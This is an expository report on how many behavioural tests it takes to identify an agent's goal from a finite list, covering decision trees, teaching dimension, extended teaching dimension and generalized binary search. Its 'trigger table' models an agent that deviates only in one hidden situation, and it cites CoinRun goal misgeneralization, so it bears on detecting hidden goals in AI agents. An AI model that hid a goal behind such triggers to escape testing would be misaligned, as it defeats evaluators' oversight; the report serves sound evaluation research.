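# How many behavioural tests it takes to identify an agent's goal among finitely many candidates

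## Goals, tests and the cost of telling goals apart

A tester can try to identify an agent's goal by putting the agent in chosen situations and watching what it does. In the finite version of the problem, the tester has a list of N candidate goals and wants to find the true one in as few tests as possible. This report assumes that the true goal is on the list and that the tester knows how an agent with each goal would respond in each situation. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly under names that do not mention goals, such as "optimal decision tree" in algorithm design and "active learning" in machine learning. Their lists contain diseases, classifiers or scientific theories instead of goals, but the mathematics is the same.

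The choice of situations matters a great deal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023) notes that the objectives "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent on such levels. A tester could therefore watch the agent play thousands of them and find out nothing about which objective it had learned. A level with the coin somewhere else can separate the two, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

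### The response table

Each objective on the list is a *candidate goal* (a "hypothesis" in most of the literature). A *test* is one situation the tester puts to the agent, together with the one response she observes. The *response table* has a row for each candidate goal and a column for each test, and each cell holds the response an agent with that goal would give. For now, every cell holds a single definite response.

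Researchers describe the table of hypotheses and test outcomes either by row or by column. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, use rows, where each hypothesis has a vector of outcomes, one per test. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, uses columns, where each test partitions the hypotheses into groups that share a response, and running the test reveals which group contains the true one. The column view is useful for counting because it shows directly that a test keeps one group and discards the rest.

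The candidate goals whose rows match every response so far make up the *version space*. It starts with all N goals and can only shrink. The search ends when one goal remains.

### A test plan is a tree

The tester may choose each test based on earlier responses. A full plan for doing so is a decision tree, whose internal nodes are tests, edges are responses and leaves are goals. The first test is at the root, and each possible response leads either to another test or, once the version space holds a single goal, to a leaf. The responses of an agent with goal g determine one path from the root to g's leaf, and the number of tests on that path is the leaf's depth, d(g).

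A plan has two natural costs:

- worst-case cost = the largest d(g) over all candidate goals;
- average cost = Σ p(g) · d(g), where p is a prior, that is, a set of probabilities over the candidate goals.

The *query complexity* of a response table is the lowest cost that any adaptive plan achieves, in the worst case or on average. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, treats it only as a way to average query counts, and a uniform prior is a common choice. Szyfelbein, like Golovin and colleagues, lets tests have different costs, so the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its tests. Here every test has a cost of one.

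### The counting bound

One lower limit on the worst case needs no knowledge of what is in the table. Suppose each test has at most k possible responses. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf, and each further level multiplies the number of leaves by at most k, so a tree of depth d has at most k^d leaves. Every candidate goal needs a leaf of its own. Hence N ≤ k^d, which gives

d ≥ log N to base k,

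rounded up to a whole number. Eight goals and yes-or-no tests require at least 3 tests, since 2³ = 8. A thousand goals require 10, and a million require 20. A test with more possible responses lowers the limit: with three responses per test, eight goals might need only 2.

The same bound follows from tracking the version space. Whatever test the tester runs, at least one of the k response groups contains at least 1/k of the remaining goals, and the true goal may be in that group. So after d tests, at least N/k^d goals may remain. Three yes-or-no tests can identify any one of eight goals only if the first splits the goals four and four, the second splits each group of four into two and two, and the third separates each remaining pair. N and k don't determine whether the table contains such tests. Two small tables, both with 8 goals and 7 yes-or-no tests, show how much the number of tests needed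 can vary.

### The threshold table

An agent walks along a route with a coin off to the side. The tester sets the length of the detour to the coin, from 1 to 7 steps. An agent with goal k, for k from 0 to 7, takes the coin if and only if the detour is at most k steps, so k measures how much the agent cares about coins. An agent with goal 0 never leaves the route. In the table, 1 means the agent takes the coin and 0 means it walks past.

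| Goal | Detour 1 | Detour 2 | Detour 3 | Detour 4 | Detour 5 | Detour 6 | Detour 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Say the true goal is 5. The tester starts in the middle, with a detour of 4 steps. The agent takes the coin, which leaves goals 4, 5, 6 and 7. She tries 6 steps next, and the agent walks past, which leaves 4 and 5. Finally she tries 5 steps, and the agent takes the coin, which leaves only goal 5. This plan takes three tests whichever goal is true, so its worst-case cost is 3, which equals the counting bound, and its average cost is also 3 under any prior.

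This is ordinary binary search. In Dasgupta's version, a threshold is hidden among m points on a line, and about log₂ m queries find the gap where it lies. Generalized binary search extends the idea of halving to tables that have no natural order.

The tester saves tests only because she can choose each one after seeing the results of the earlier ones. Goals 4 and 5 differ only in the column for detour 5, and every other pair of neighbouring goals also differs in just one column, which is different for each pair. If she had to fix her list of tests in advance, she would need all seven.

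### The trigger table

Now suppose an agent behaves as expected in all of seven situations, except perhaps one. Goal i, for i from 1 to 7, makes the agent deviate only in situation i, and goal 0 never makes it deviate. Here 1 stands for a deviation.

| Goal | Sit. 1 | Sit. 2 | Sit. 3 | Sit. 4 | Sit. 5 | Sit. 6 | Sit. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
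| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose again that the true goal is 5, and that the tester tries the situations in order. The first four tests produce no deviation, and each rules out one goal. The fifth produces a deviation, which identifies the goal. If the true goal were 0, she would need all seven tests, because goals 0 and 7 would both remain after six tests without a deviation.

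Changing the order of the tests does not reduce the number needed in the worst case. The proof uses an adversary argument from Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). The adversary has not settled on a true goal and answers "no deviation" to every test. Each answer rules out at most one goal, so at least one goal always fits all the answers so far. Narrowing eight goals to one therefore takes seven tests in the worst case, compared with the counting bound of three.

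Angluin states the result more generally. If each goal is treated as the set of situations in which it deviates, and every pair of the N sets has the same intersection, a tester needs at least N − 1 queries of this kind in the worst case. The sets in the trigger table never overlap, so every intersection is empty and the lemma applies with N = 8. In Angluin's example, a tester looks for a hidden binary string of length n by trying one string per query. For a 20-bit string, the counting bound is 20 queries, but the worst case is 1,048,575.

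The trigger table's pattern also turns up in a standard setting. Dasgupta places m points on a circle and considers every way a straight line can divide them. A line can cut off any single point, or none, which reproduces the trigger table with m columns. Telling some of these divisions apart requires querying all m points. Moving from a threshold on a line to a line in the plane therefore raises the worst case from about log m queries to m. Lecture notes from the University of Washington list the two patterns side by side as "thresholds" and "needle in a haystack".

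The average number of tests is only somewhat lower than the worst case. As long as nothing happens, each test removes one goal, so the best strategy places the seven trigger goals at depths 1 to 7 of the tree, with goal 0 also at depth 7. Under a uniform prior, the average is 35/8, or about 4.4 tests, but this figure depends heavily on the prior. If goal 1 has probability one half and the others share the rest equally, the tester tries situation 1 first and needs 2.9 tests on average. This can be below the counting bound of 3 because that bound applies only to the worst case. If goal 0 has probability one half instead, the average rises to 5.5, because goal 0 is at depth 7 whatever the order of the tests.

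### Goals with the same row

If two goals have identical rows in the table, every test either keeps both or rules out both, so no plan can separate them. The standard formulations exclude this case. Szyfelbein assumes that for every pair of hypotheses, some test separates them, and Golovin and colleagues assume that no two hypotheses give the same outcomes on all tests. In practice, the tester satisfies this assumption by merging goals with identical rows into one entry.

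Merging is very common when the goals are reward functions, which assign a number to each state or move. The agent maximises the discounted total of these numbers. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. For example, an agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states acts the same way as one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh regard such pairs as the same incentives expressed in different units.

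A less obvious case is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along an endless path from s₀, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the terms continue to cancel until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The total discounted reward of every path from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same even though the individual rewards may look nothing like the originals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises, for a fixed environment, all the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies. No number of demonstrations can distinguish rewards that differ only by these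 changes.

Two candidate goals may predict the same behaviour in every possible test, or only in the tests run so far. Amin and Singh call the first case representational unidentifiability and the second experimental unidentifiability. Their example of the second is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that adds no steps. Behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations, but changing the walls can distinguish them. In one rebuilt maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which also gives some information about how much it values each square. CoinRun was another case of experimental unidentifiability, and it too was resolved by adding a test.

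Treating merged goals as one is harmless for predicting responses to the tests in the table, but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong form of this for rewards that may depend on where a move ends up. Given any reward function and two environments, one can construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies in the first environment but any chosen expected rewards in the second, at every state and action where the environments' dynamics differ.

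### What the two assumptions rule out

Efficient plans rely heavily on the table. In the threshold example, the tester ran three tests and inferred the other four responses. Suppose the agent takes the coin at detours of 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps, a pattern that is not on the list. The tester tries 4 steps (no), 2 steps (yes) and 3 steps (yes), and concludes that the goal is 3. Her results are consistent with that conclusion, but she will wrongly predict that the agent won't take the coin at 6 steps.

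An error in the table can also eliminate the true goal. If the true goal is 5 but the agent misjudges distances and turns down a 4-step detour, the first test rules out goal 5, and pure elimination cannot restore it. In the optimal-decision-tree literature, the known table is part of the problem's definition. For example, *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) specifies that each query has a known response for each hypothesis. For real agents, a known table is a substantial assumption. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal if the observer sees everything, can design the environments, and faces an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments.

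Some candidate goals do not have a definite row. If a reward function is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021, *Value Alignment Verification*), so an agent with this goal is indifferent and may behave in any way. Amin and Singh therefore do not require their algorithm to recognise it. A tester with a finite list must either leave such a goal off or fill its row with the probabilities of an indifferent agent's choices.

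Two complications make goals harder to tell apart. First, responses may be partly random, through errors that are fresh on every run or errors that recur. The cells then contain probabilities, and a single response shifts the odds among the goals without ruling any of them out. Second, two goals may predict almost the same behaviour, so their rows differ only in a few rare situations or by a small margin in probability.

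## Verifying a single goal: teaching dimension

A tester who already has a guess about the agent's goal can need fewer tests than one who starts without a guess. If she suspects goal 3 in the threshold table, she can test just the detours of 3 and 4 steps, because an agent that takes the coin at 3 steps and walks past it at 4 must have goal 3. That takes two tests, while finding an unknown goal in the same table took three. The difference can be much larger. In some tables, confirming a guess takes one test and finding an unknown goal takes thousands.

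Responses are still free of error here, and every test has two possible responses.

### Teaching sets

A *teaching set* for goal g is a set of tests on which no other candidate goal predicts all the same responses as g. TD(g) is the size of the smallest such set. The *teaching dimension* of the table, TD, is the largest TD(g) over all candidate goals.

The term "teaching dimension" comes from Goldman and Kearns's *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992), which studies a teacher who knows the right answer and picks examples for a student. The examples must work for any student who considers only hypotheses that fit the evidence. Without this rule, the teacher and student could agree on a code in which the choice of example reveals the answer. Shinohara and Miyano arrived at the same framework independently.

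A tester who has guessed the agent's goal is in the teacher's position, except that her guess may be wrong. She predicts the guessed goal's responses to the tests in its teaching set, then runs those tests. If every response matches, the guess is confirmed. A mismatch refutes it but may leave several other goals possible. She can choose all the tests in advance because she continues only while the responses match her predictions. Brown and colleagues' value alignment verification is the same task for agents that maximise a reward.

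The threshold table has TD = 2, because goals 1 to 6 each need two tests, one with the longest detour the agent accepts and one with the shortest it refuses. Either test alone would not rule out a neighbouring goal. Goals 0 and 7 need only one test, because an agent that refuses a 1-step detour must have goal 0 and an agent that accepts a 7-step detour must have goal 7.

In the trigger table, one test is enough to confirm any goal from 1 to 7. For example, a deviation in situation 5 confirms goal 5. Confirming goal 0 takes all seven tests, because skipping any situation leaves the corresponding goal possible, so the teaching dimension is 7.

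The teaching dimension of a table of N goals is at most N − 1, because the tester can pick one separating test for each of the other goals. Goldman and Kearns use the trigger table with the responses reversed to show that some tables reach this limit.

Finding the smallest teaching set is a covering problem. Each test covers the goals it separates from g, and the tester wants the fewest tests that together cover all N − 1 other goals. For goal 3 in the threshold table, detour 3 covers goals 0, 1 and 2, and detour 4 covers goals 4 to 7. For goal 0 in the trigger table, each test covers a single goal. Goldman and Kearns prove that this problem is equivalent to minimum set cover, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case. A greedy rule that keeps adding the test that covers the most remaining goals comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set's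 size.

### Why easy confirmation does not make identification easy

In any plan that identifies the goal, the responses along the path to g's leaf leave only g in the version space, so the tests on that path form a teaching set for g. Hence d(g) ≥ TD(g) for every goal, and the worst-case number of tests is at least TD, as Goldman and Kearns observe. For the trigger table, this lower bound is again seven tests.

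The same inequality gives a lower bound on the average number of tests, though often a loose one. Under a uniform prior, TD(g) averages 14/8 = 1.75 in both tables, while the best plans average 3 tests for the threshold table and about 4.4 for the trigger table.

A tester who doesn't know the agent's goal may need many tests even when the teaching dimension is low. If we remove goal 0 from the trigger table, the agent must deviate in some situation. One test is then enough to confirm any of the seven remaining goals, so TD drops from 7 to 1. But a tester who doesn't know the goal may see no deviation in the first five situations she tries, which leaves two goals, so she still needs six tests in the worst case.

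Goldman and Kearns prove that every table with TD = N − 1 behaves this way, in that removing one particular goal lowers the teaching dimension to 1. If goal f needs N − 1 tests, each of those tests must separate f from exactly one other goal, because otherwise a smaller set would do. All the remaining goals agree with f on that test, so the test separates the one exception from every other goal and is a teaching set for it.

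*Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) compares teaching with querying on a larger list, which translates easily into goals. Suppose each situation has six yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark and whether anyone is watching. A goal can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, and the agent acts only when all the goal's requirements are met. This gives 3⁶ = 729 possible goals, and at most 7 tests confirm any one of them. Up to two tests use situations in which the agent should act, to show which features the goal ignores. The others take one of those situations and change a single feature, with one test for each feature the goal doesn't ignore.

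Cakmak and Thomaz put the number of queries needed to identify an unknown goal between 10, from the counting bound, and 64, the number of possible situations. The true number is near 64, because 64 of the goals specify all six features and finding the right one among them takes 63 tests in the worst case. This is the same problem as Angluin's search for a hidden binary string, here 6 bits long.

### Response patterns that match no goal

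The shortened trigger table needs many tests because of a response pattern that matches none of its goals: no deviation in any situation. A tester who has seen no deviation in five situations can still have two candidates that fit. In *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning*, Hegedüs (1995) extended the teaching dimension to cover such patterns.

Let h be any assignment of a response to every test, whether or not it is the row of some goal. A *specifying set* for h is a set of tests on which at most one candidate goal agrees with h, and XTD(h) is the size of the smallest specifying set. The *extended teaching dimension*, XTD, is the largest XTD(h) over all 2^m possible assignments for m tests. When h is the row of a goal, the specifying sets for h are exactly that goal's teaching sets, so XTD is never smaller than TD.

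In the threshold table, any pattern that is not a goal's row contains a refusal at some length followed by an acceptance at the next. No threshold goal matches both responses, so two tests are still enough for every pattern, and XTD = 2. In the trigger table, a pattern with one or more deviations needs only one test, in a situation where it deviates. The pattern with no deviations is goal 0's row and needs seven tests, so XTD = 7. Without goal 0, the same pattern needs six tests to narrow the list to one goal, so XTD = 6 even though TD = 1.

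Specifying sets also help check the assumption that the true goal is on the list. In an earlier example, the agent took the coin at detours of 1, 2, 3 and 6 steps, and the tester wrongly concluded that it had goal 3. Tests at 5 and 6 steps would have ruled out every threshold goal. *On Polynomial Time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (Bshouty and Makhoul, 2018) shows that eliminating every candidate that disagrees with a pattern takes at most one more test than a specifying set. However, the tester has to suspect the right pattern before she knows which tests to run.

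The list also has to be finite. If there were infinitely many threshold goals, two tests would still confirm any one of them. But an agent that had accepted every detour so far would fit infinitely many goals, no matter how many tests had been run. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) proves that, for families a computer can enumerate, XTD is finite only when the family is finite.

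### A lower bound from XTD

Let q be the worst-case query complexity. Then

q ≥ max(XTD, log₂ N).

The log₂ N part is the counting bound. For the XTD part, let h be the pattern with the largest XTD(h), and consider a best plan in which every test splits the version space. Both branches of each test then contain at least one goal, so the path through the tree that agrees with h ends at a leaf with a single goal g. Only g agrees with h on all the tests along this path, so those tests form a specifying set for h, and there are at least XTD of them. If the agent's goal is g, the tester has to run them all.

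The argument works even if no agent on the list would follow h to the end, because h only has to match one of the goals until the search stops.

Letting the tester choose tests at random hardly weakens the counting bound. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) shows that she still needs at least log₂ N − 1 tests to identify the goal with probability 3/4.

### An upper bound from the majority response

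XTD also limits how many tests a good plan can need:

q ≤ XTD · log₂ N.

The plan that achieves this works in rounds. At the start of each round, the tester notes the response that most of the remaining goals predict for each test, breaking ties arbitrarily. These majority responses form a pattern h, which may not match any goal's row. She then runs all the tests in a smallest specifying set for h, which has at most XTD tests.

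If every response agrees with h, at most one goal is left, and it must be the true goal because the true goal is on the list. If a response disagrees, it rules out every goal that predicted the majority response to that test, which is at least half of the version space. She then stops the round and begins another with the remaining goals. N goals can be halved at most log₂ N times, rounded down, before one remains, so there are at most that many rounds. Multiplying this limit by XTD gives the bound.

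Suppose the true goal in the threshold table is 5. If the tie at 4 steps counts as acceptance, the majority response among the eight goals is to accept each detour up to 4 steps and refuse each longer one. This matches goal 4's row, whose specifying set is detours 4 and 5. The agent accepts both. Its second response contradicts the majority and leaves goals 5, 6 and 7. Among these, the majority response is to accept 6 steps and refuse 7. The tester tries 6 next, and the agent refuses, which leaves only goal 5 after three tests. For goals 6 and 7, the same plan takes four tests, one more than binary search.

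| Table | N | TD | XTD | Lower bound | Tests needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Trigger | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
| Trigger without goal 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The lower bound is exact in all three cases. The upper bound is loose, and for the trigger table it exceeds seven, the total number of tests. The proof assumes only that each contradiction of the majority removes at least half of the goals, but a deviation in the trigger table removes all but one.

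Still, the two bounds together limit the error. XTD and log₂ N are both at most q, so their product is at most q². If a table has a plan that needs 20 tests, the table's upper bound is at most 400.

### The sharper upper bound

Hegedüs's sharper bound, in the form Bshouty and Makhoul give, is

q ≤ XTD + (XTD / log₂ XTD) · log₂ N.

Bshouty and Makhoul credit the sharper bound to Moshkov. With XTD = 16 and about a million goals (N = 2²⁰), the simple bound gives 320 tests and the sharper one gives 96, while the lower bound is 20. The sharper bound is an improvement only when XTD is fairly large; for the threshold table, it gives 8 tests and the simple bound gives 6.

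*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* derives the saving as follows. The tester fixes a small fraction ε. Whenever some test splits the version space so that each response keeps at least a fraction ε of the goals, she runs it and eliminates at least that fraction whatever the agent does. When no such test exists, more than 1 − ε of the remaining goals predict the same response on each test, so she runs a specifying set for the pattern of these majority responses. The search ends if all the agent's responses match this pattern. Otherwise, less than a fraction ε of the goals remains.

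Say this second kind of outcome happens k times. The k surprises shrink the list by a factor of at least (1/ε)^k, which leaves less work for the ordinary splitting tests, each of which divides the list by at least 1/(1 − ε). The total comes to at most

(log₂ N − k · log₂(1/ε)) / log₂(1/(1 − ε)) + k · XTD,

plus up to XTD tests for a specifying set that ends the search. A larger k adds tests through the last term and saves them through the first. The tester can choose ε so that the two effects cancel, which happens when XTD equals log₂(1/ε) / log₂(1/(1 − ε)). For large XTD, that makes ε roughly ln(XTD)/XTD, and the total, apart from the final specifying set, is close to (XTD / log₂ XTD) · log₂ N.

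No formula that uses only XTD and N can give a much better bound. Bshouty and Makhoul report a construction of Moshkov's that needs a number of tests within a constant factor of this bound. Other tables with the same N and XTD may need far fewer tests, but finding that out requires more information about the table than these two numbers.

Finding a smallest specifying set is NP-hard, as is finding a smallest teaching set, and the tester may have to search through every combination of XTD tests. This is manageable when XTD is 2 or 3, but the work grows very quickly as XTD increases.

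### Settling for an approximately correct goal

Exact identification requires the tester to separate two goals even if they differ in only one situation out of a million. Hanneke (2007), in *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning*, adapted the extended teaching dimension to approximate identification. In this setting, situations come from a probability distribution, and the tester may name any goal that disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction ε of them.

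XTD can be adapted by drawing a pool of m situations at random, keeping only those columns of the response table, merging any goals whose rows have become identical, and taking the XTD of the smaller table. Hanneke defined versions of TD and XTD on such pools that depend on the distribution of situations, and used them to prove upper and lower bounds on the number of tests. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses the *extended teaching dimension growth function*, which is the largest XTD that any pool of m situations can produce and so does not depend on the distribution. This function is closely related to the star number, the size of the largest trigger table contained in a response table.

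The majority plan works unchanged for a finite list. Suppose a goal disagrees with the true one on more than a share ε of situations. It matches the true goal on all m situations in the pool with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). With N goals on the list, the chance that any such goal matches the true one on the whole pool is at most N · e^(−εm). This is below δ once m reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. For a thousand goals, a tolerance of 1% and 95% confidence, the pool needs 991 situations.

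The tester only has to identify the right row of the smaller table, so she does not have to run all 991 tests. Identifying the row takes at most the table's XTD times log₂ N tests. If the thousand goals are thresholds, any pool has an XTD of at most 2, and 18 tests are enough.

A long list of triggers also requires far fewer tests. Suppose no two triggers cover the same situation. Then fewer than 1/ε triggers can each cover more than ε of situations, so with a tolerance of 1% there are at most 99 of these, however long the list is. The tester runs one test for each of them. If the agent never deviates, she names goal 0, which is wrong on at most 1% of situations, though the agent may still have one of the rarer triggers. If there were 999 triggers that each covered 0.1% of situations, she could name goal 0 without running any tests and still meet the standard.

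Hanneke's paper also has a bound for agents whose errors recur on every repetition of a test.

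## Choosing the most even split: generalized binary search

The majority plan requires finding a smallest specifying set in every round, which is NP-hard. *Generalized binary search* (GBS) requires only counting. At each step, the tester counts how many of the remaining goals would lead to each response on each test, then runs the test that divides the goals most evenly. Garey and Graham (1974) studied this rule as the "splitting algorithm" in *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing* and described it as the most common heuristic for problems such as medical diagnosis, fault-finding and species identification.

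### The algorithm

Let +1 stand for "yes" (the agent takes the coin, or deviates) and −1 for "no".

1. Start with all N candidate goals in the version space.
2. For each test, add up the responses that the remaining goals predict. Choose the test whose sum is closest to zero, breaking ties arbitrarily.
3. Run that test and remove every goal that predicted the other response.
4. Stop if one goal is left. Otherwise go back to step 2.

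In the threshold table, 8 − j goals accept a detour of j steps and j goals refuse it, so the sums for detours 1 to 7 are 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −6. GBS picks the detour of 4 steps, whose sum is zero. If the agent refuses, goals 0 to 3 remain, and the sum is now zero for the detour of 2 steps. This produces the same binary search as before, without using the order of the detours.

In each situation in the trigger table, one goal predicts a deviation and the other seven predict none. All seven sums are −6, so GBS picks a situation arbitrarily. If the agent doesn't deviate, the other six situations tie at −5, and each further test without a deviation leaves the remaining situations tied again. GBS may need all seven tests, but the adversary argument showed that no plan has a better worst case.

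When several tests tie for the most even split, the choice among them can affect how many tests GBS needs. Garey and Graham give an example with six goals and six tests, which return "yes" for goals {1}, {2}, {5}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The last three tie, each splitting the goals two against four. If the tester starts with {1, 3}, GBS never needs more than three tests. If she starts with {1, 2} and the answer is "no", four goals remain that no test splits evenly, and she may need four tests in total. GBS chooses each test only by its immediate split, and on large tables the average number of tests it uses can be any multiple of the best plan's.

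For tests with more than two responses, Zhuo and Nagarajan choose the test that eliminates the most goals in expectation. With eight equally likely goals, an even yes-or-no split eliminates 4 on average, and a split into groups of 3, 3 and 2 eliminates 5.25. The rest of this section covers only tests with two responses.

### Even splits at every stage

A good first split is not enough for GBS to finish in about log N tests, because the goals that remain must split well too. Nowak, in *Generalized Binary Search*, starts from a condition on every group of goals that could remain. Suppose that for any group of two or more goals, some test has at least a share β of the group on its smaller side. Each step then leaves at most a share 1 − β of the version space, so at most N(1 − β)ⁿ goals remain after n tests. GBS finishes within

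log N / log(1/(1 − β))

tests, rounded up. If β stays the same as the list grows, this is a constant times log N.

When every step allows an exactly even split, GBS reaches the counting bound. *Game of Thought* (2026) uses this fact in an adversarial version of twenty questions for language models. The threshold table has β = 1/3, because three goals can only be split into one and two. The trigger table has β = 1/8, and a longer list of triggers has β = 1/N.

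Reasonably even splits are also close to necessary for a short plan. Garey and Graham start from a plan that never needs more than D tests. For any group of two or more goals, they follow the plan along whichever branch keeps more of the group. If every test on that path split off less than 1/(2D) of the original group, D tests would remove less than half of it, leaving more than one goal at the end of the plan. So some test must split off at least that share. For example, if a table has a 10-test plan, every such group has a test that splits off at least a twentieth of it.

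Having a test for every possible division of the list guarantees even splits. Garey and Graham credit Sandelius with showing that GBS is then optimal when all goals are equally likely. But even eight goals can be divided in 127 ways, and few testers can arrange a situation for each one.

Checking β directly is also impractical for long lists. Eight goals form 247 groups of two or more, and a hundred goals form more than 10³⁰. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) therefore replaces the condition on groups with two properties that are easier to check.

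### Coherence

Suppose the tester picks her test at random, using probabilities P of her choice. Each goal then has an average response between −1 and +1, and the average is 0 if the goal says "yes" exactly half the time. The *coherence parameter* c* measures how close to 0 she can bring all the goals at once:

c* = min over P of max over goals h of | Σ P(x) · h(x) |,

where the sum runs over the tests x, and h(x) is goal h's response to x. If c* = 0, some mix of tests makes every goal say "yes" half the time. If c* = 0.8, she can find a mix in which every goal gives each response at least 10% of the time, but no mix does better for all goals.

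The trigger table has c* = 1 because an agent with goal 0 answers "no" to every test, so no choice of P can change the average of its answers. The threshold table also has c* = 1, since an agent with goal 0 refuses every detour from 1 to 7 steps and an agent with goal 7 accepts them all.

Adding two tests to the threshold table makes the theorem applicable. One is a detour of 0 steps, which the agent accepts whatever its goal, and the other is a detour of 8 steps, which it always refuses. Choosing each with probability one half gives every goal an average of 0, so c* = 0. GBS never runs either of these tests, because neither can eliminate a goal.

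### Neighbourliness

Two tests are *k-neighbours* if at most k goals respond to them differently. A table is *k-neighbourly* if the tester can get from any test to any other by moving only between k-neighbours.

In the threshold table, lengthening a detour from j to j + 1 steps changes only the response of goal j, so the whole range from 0 to 8 steps is a chain of 1-neighbours and k = 1. In the trigger table, only goals i and j respond differently between situations i and j, so k = 2.

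A table can have small k and still be slow to search, as the trigger table shows. Adding tests on which all the goals agree does not help. If the tester adds one situation in which every goal deviates and one in which none does, c* falls from 1 to 0, but k rises from 2 to 7 because any step to the situation in which every goal deviates changes at least seven goals' responses.

Any table with such a pair of agreed tests has c* = 0. The remaining question is whether a path of tests connects the two, with only a few goals switching from "no" to "yes" at each step.

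### Nowak's theorem

If a table is k-neighbourly and has coherence parameter c*, GBS finds the true goal in at most

log N / log(1/λ) tests, rounded up, where λ = max{ (1 + c*)/2, (k + 1)/(k + 2) }.

The proof shows that each test leaves at most a fraction λ of the version space. Let V be the number of goals remaining, and let c be any number from c* up to 1. Under the best mix P, every goal's average response lies between −c and c, so the average over all V goals does too. If some test's responses, summed over the V goals, total between −cV and cV, that test leaves at most a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the goals.

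If no test has a sum in that range, one test must have a sum above cV and another a sum below −cV, or the mix could not average out. On a path of k-neighbours from the first test to the second, the sum must jump at some step from above cV to below −cV, a change of more than 2cV. At most k goals change their response in a step, and each moves the sum by 2, so the change is at most 2k. Hence V < k/c, so a good split can be missing only when fewer than k/c goals remain. GBS can still eliminate at least one of them, because no two goals have the same row. One goal is then more than a share c/k of those remaining, so the test leaves less than a share 1 − c/k.

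The last step is to choose c. The shares (1 + c)/2 and 1 − c/k are equal at c = k/(k + 2), where both equal (k + 1)/(k + 2). If c* is larger than k/(k + 2), the best allowed choice is c = c*, and the share is (1 + c*)/2.

For the threshold table with the two added detours, c* = 0 and k = 1, so λ = 2/3. The bound is log 8 / log 1.5 = 5.13, which rounds up to 6 tests, while GBS needs only 3. The bound is higher because the theorem allows for a one-against-two split at every step, although that can be the best split only when three goals remain. For a thousand thresholds, the bound is 18 tests and binary search needs 10. With k = 1 and small c*, the bound is about 1.71 · log₂ N.

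The theorem gives no bound for the trigger table, since c* = 1 makes λ = 1. Adding the two agreed situations gives λ = 8/9 and a bound of 18 tests, which is useless because there are only seven informative situations. Removing goal 0 instead gives c* = 5/7 and a bound of 13, but the tester needs only 6. Nowak considers the same pattern as N non-overlapping ranges, where c* = 1 − 2/N.

### Changing the tests

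Nowak points out that different tests can make the same list of goals easy to search. In the trigger table, each situation contains one trigger. Suppose the tester can put several triggers into one situation, and the agent deviates whenever its own trigger is among them. She can use a situation with trigger 1, one with triggers 1 and 2, and so on up to all seven. Each added trigger changes one goal's response. The result is the threshold table with its rows in a different order, so three tests are enough. She would start with triggers 1 to 4 together, which separates goals 1 to 4 from goals 5, 6, 7 and 0.

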